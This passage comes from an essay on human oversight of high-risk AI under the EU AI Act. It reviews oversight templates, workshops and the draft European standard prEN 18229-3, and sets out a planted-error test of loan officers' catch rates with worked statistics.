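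The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, comes closest to Green's position. It argued that the law should acknowledge that human oversight cannot always succeed, and that randomised trials should be part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems before they reach the market. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which can still change the product. But the provider would test its system with people it has recruited, under conditions it has chosen. It could truthfully report that loan officers catch most errors when they have ten minutes per file, then sell the system to a bank that allows two minutes, where the result may not hold.

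The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on those conditions. It recommends enough time for review, stable jobs, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. Operators should be able to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. Outside auditors should regularly examine both how the system performs and how much staff depend on it. For important decisions, the EDPS suggests having two people decide. If they work in parallel without knowing each other's answer, neither can simply go along with the other.

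Where there are too many decisions to review, the EDPS accepts checking a sample. It warns that these checks come after the decisions have been made, so a wrongly refused applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy, and that applicants outside the sample get no protection. A private bank can ignore these recommendations.

Gaube and colleagues observe that one person can't oversee everything. They therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Their template has a form for each type to record who monitors which signals, how they assess the risk and what they can do about it.

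One of their completed examples concerns an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their ratings. The hiring manager gets a warning about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the rating to assess the applicant herself. A technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the ratings of different groups. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem concerns fairness. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the system.

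This division makes sense because the manager could hardly detect a bias against non-native speakers from one interview, whereas the technician might see it within weeks. Filling in the form was also useful because it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But the completed form leaves interventions to each overseer's training and discretion. It sets no error rate at which the manager must disregard a rating and no minimum time per applicant. It also makes the manager responsible for finishing the task quickly, while listing limited time as a risk. A regulator could learn from the form who is responsible, but not whether the manager ever catches a bad rating.

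Checklists have the same limit. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's design duties into guiding questions for providers of hiring systems. They also found a problem when a provider builds its product on another company's language model. The provider remains responsible for the finished system but may not get the technical information it needs to show compliance, which weakens the deployer's oversight.

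Workshops can show why an arrangement that seems sound in theory is miserable to work in. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, 12 participants oversaw an AI system that marked tests. Two of the four groups then designed an interface without an accept button for each test, so that they would not be tempted to re-mark every test themselves. One participant wanted to begin with the AI's least certain grades, "where they need me most". Another felt bad about repeatedly taking points away from students, while a participant who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed had a better experience.

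A loan officer might likewise find it more satisfying to identify wrongly refused applicants than to look for bad loans, but a bank that wants both should not let her choose according to what she enjoys. Some participants also wanted the AI to behave like a human colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. The preferences of twelve people using paper prototypes can suggest what to test, but they are not evidence that an interface reduces errors.

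### The draft European standard

Many providers will probably leave these questions to a European standard, since companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until such standards exist. Its description of the draft standard prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, is out of date. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

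A draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft can give providers the presumption of compliance only after the standards bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission took that last step for a quality management standard in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, which determines whether Article 14 applies.

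The draft's table of contents lists three kinds of oversight: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the bank, these could mean re-reading last week's refusals, responding to a warning that refusals have doubled, and watching scores as they come in. Separate clauses cover overloaded overseers and cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time. Another group of clauses covers measures the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. This group bears directly on the gap that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

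The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. But the draft covers awareness and testing in less than a page, so it can hardly prescribe sample sizes and pass marks for every sector. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so providers would still bear most of the burden of showing that oversight works.

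An international standard offering guidance on human oversight is also being developed. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open for comment until February 2026.

People outside the standards bodies have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Gyevnar and colleagues had worried about industry's influence in these bodies, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture standardisation. Providers have an interest in a standard that accepts an on-screen warning as sufficient.

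### A test with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle requirements like effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing an overseer means watching how she responds to wrong outputs. The EDPS describes a scheme of this kind already used with security screeners, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed them.

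The bank could adapt the idea as follows, using its 1,200 files:

1. Two senior employees separately decide what the right answer was in old applications, and keep only the files on which they agree.
2. They plant an error in 200 of these files that pushes the score across the cut-off. In one, the payslip gives a monthly income of €3,200 but the system receives €2,300. The other 1,000 files keep their correct scores.
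3. Over about a month, the bank mixes the files into the normal work of 20 loan officers. Each gets ten planted errors and 50 sound files among roughly 1,000. The officers know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files belong to them.
4. The bank intercepts the decisions on test files, so that no applicant receives one.
5. It counts the share of planted errors that the officers reject (*a*) and the share of correct scores that they wrongly reject (*b*).

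The bank must set the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise it could measure a catch rate of 45 per cent and then decide that 40 was enough. Suppose it requires good evidence that *a* is at least 60 per cent and *b* at most 2 per cent. The officers catch 140 of the 200 planted errors and wrongly override ten of the 1,000 correct scores. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 63 to 76 per cent for *a* and from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent for *b*, so the bank passes. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike.

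This avoids both problems of proof. The bank knows the right answers because it planted the errors, and it measures how often officers catch them across many decisions instead of guessing why an officer accepted one score. The bank also tests officers under its own workload and incentives, which a provider's trial cannot do.

However, a pass is meaningful only for a particular system. With *a* at 60 per cent and *b* at 2 per cent, review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 3.2 per cent of cases. If a new version gets only 1 per cent of 1,000 applications wrong, officers who just meet the pass mark remove six errors and add about 20. The bank would have to raise the pass mark each time the system improved, and it can only estimate the system's real error rate.

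Planted errors also differ from natural ones, because a mistyped income leaves a trace in the file and a formula that slightly underrates every self-employed applicant does not. Officers could pass the test easily and still miss that unfairness, so the bank would also need someone to compare results across groups. The test leaves out the borderline cases where judgement matters most, because the bank keeps only files on which two senior employees agree. On the other hand, the applications are old, so a telephone call to the applicant or her employer would reveal the test. If the bank blocks such calls, officers may miss some errors they would catch in real life.

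Knowing about the test may make officers more attentive, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the bank keeps planting errors. The bank also cannot use the results to grade individual officers, because an officer who would catch 70 per cent of such errors in the long run still has about a 15 per cent chance of catching five or fewer out of ten. If the bank disciplined her for that, it would be shifting blame to front-line staff, which Green criticised, and her colleagues would probably start overriding anything that looked odd.
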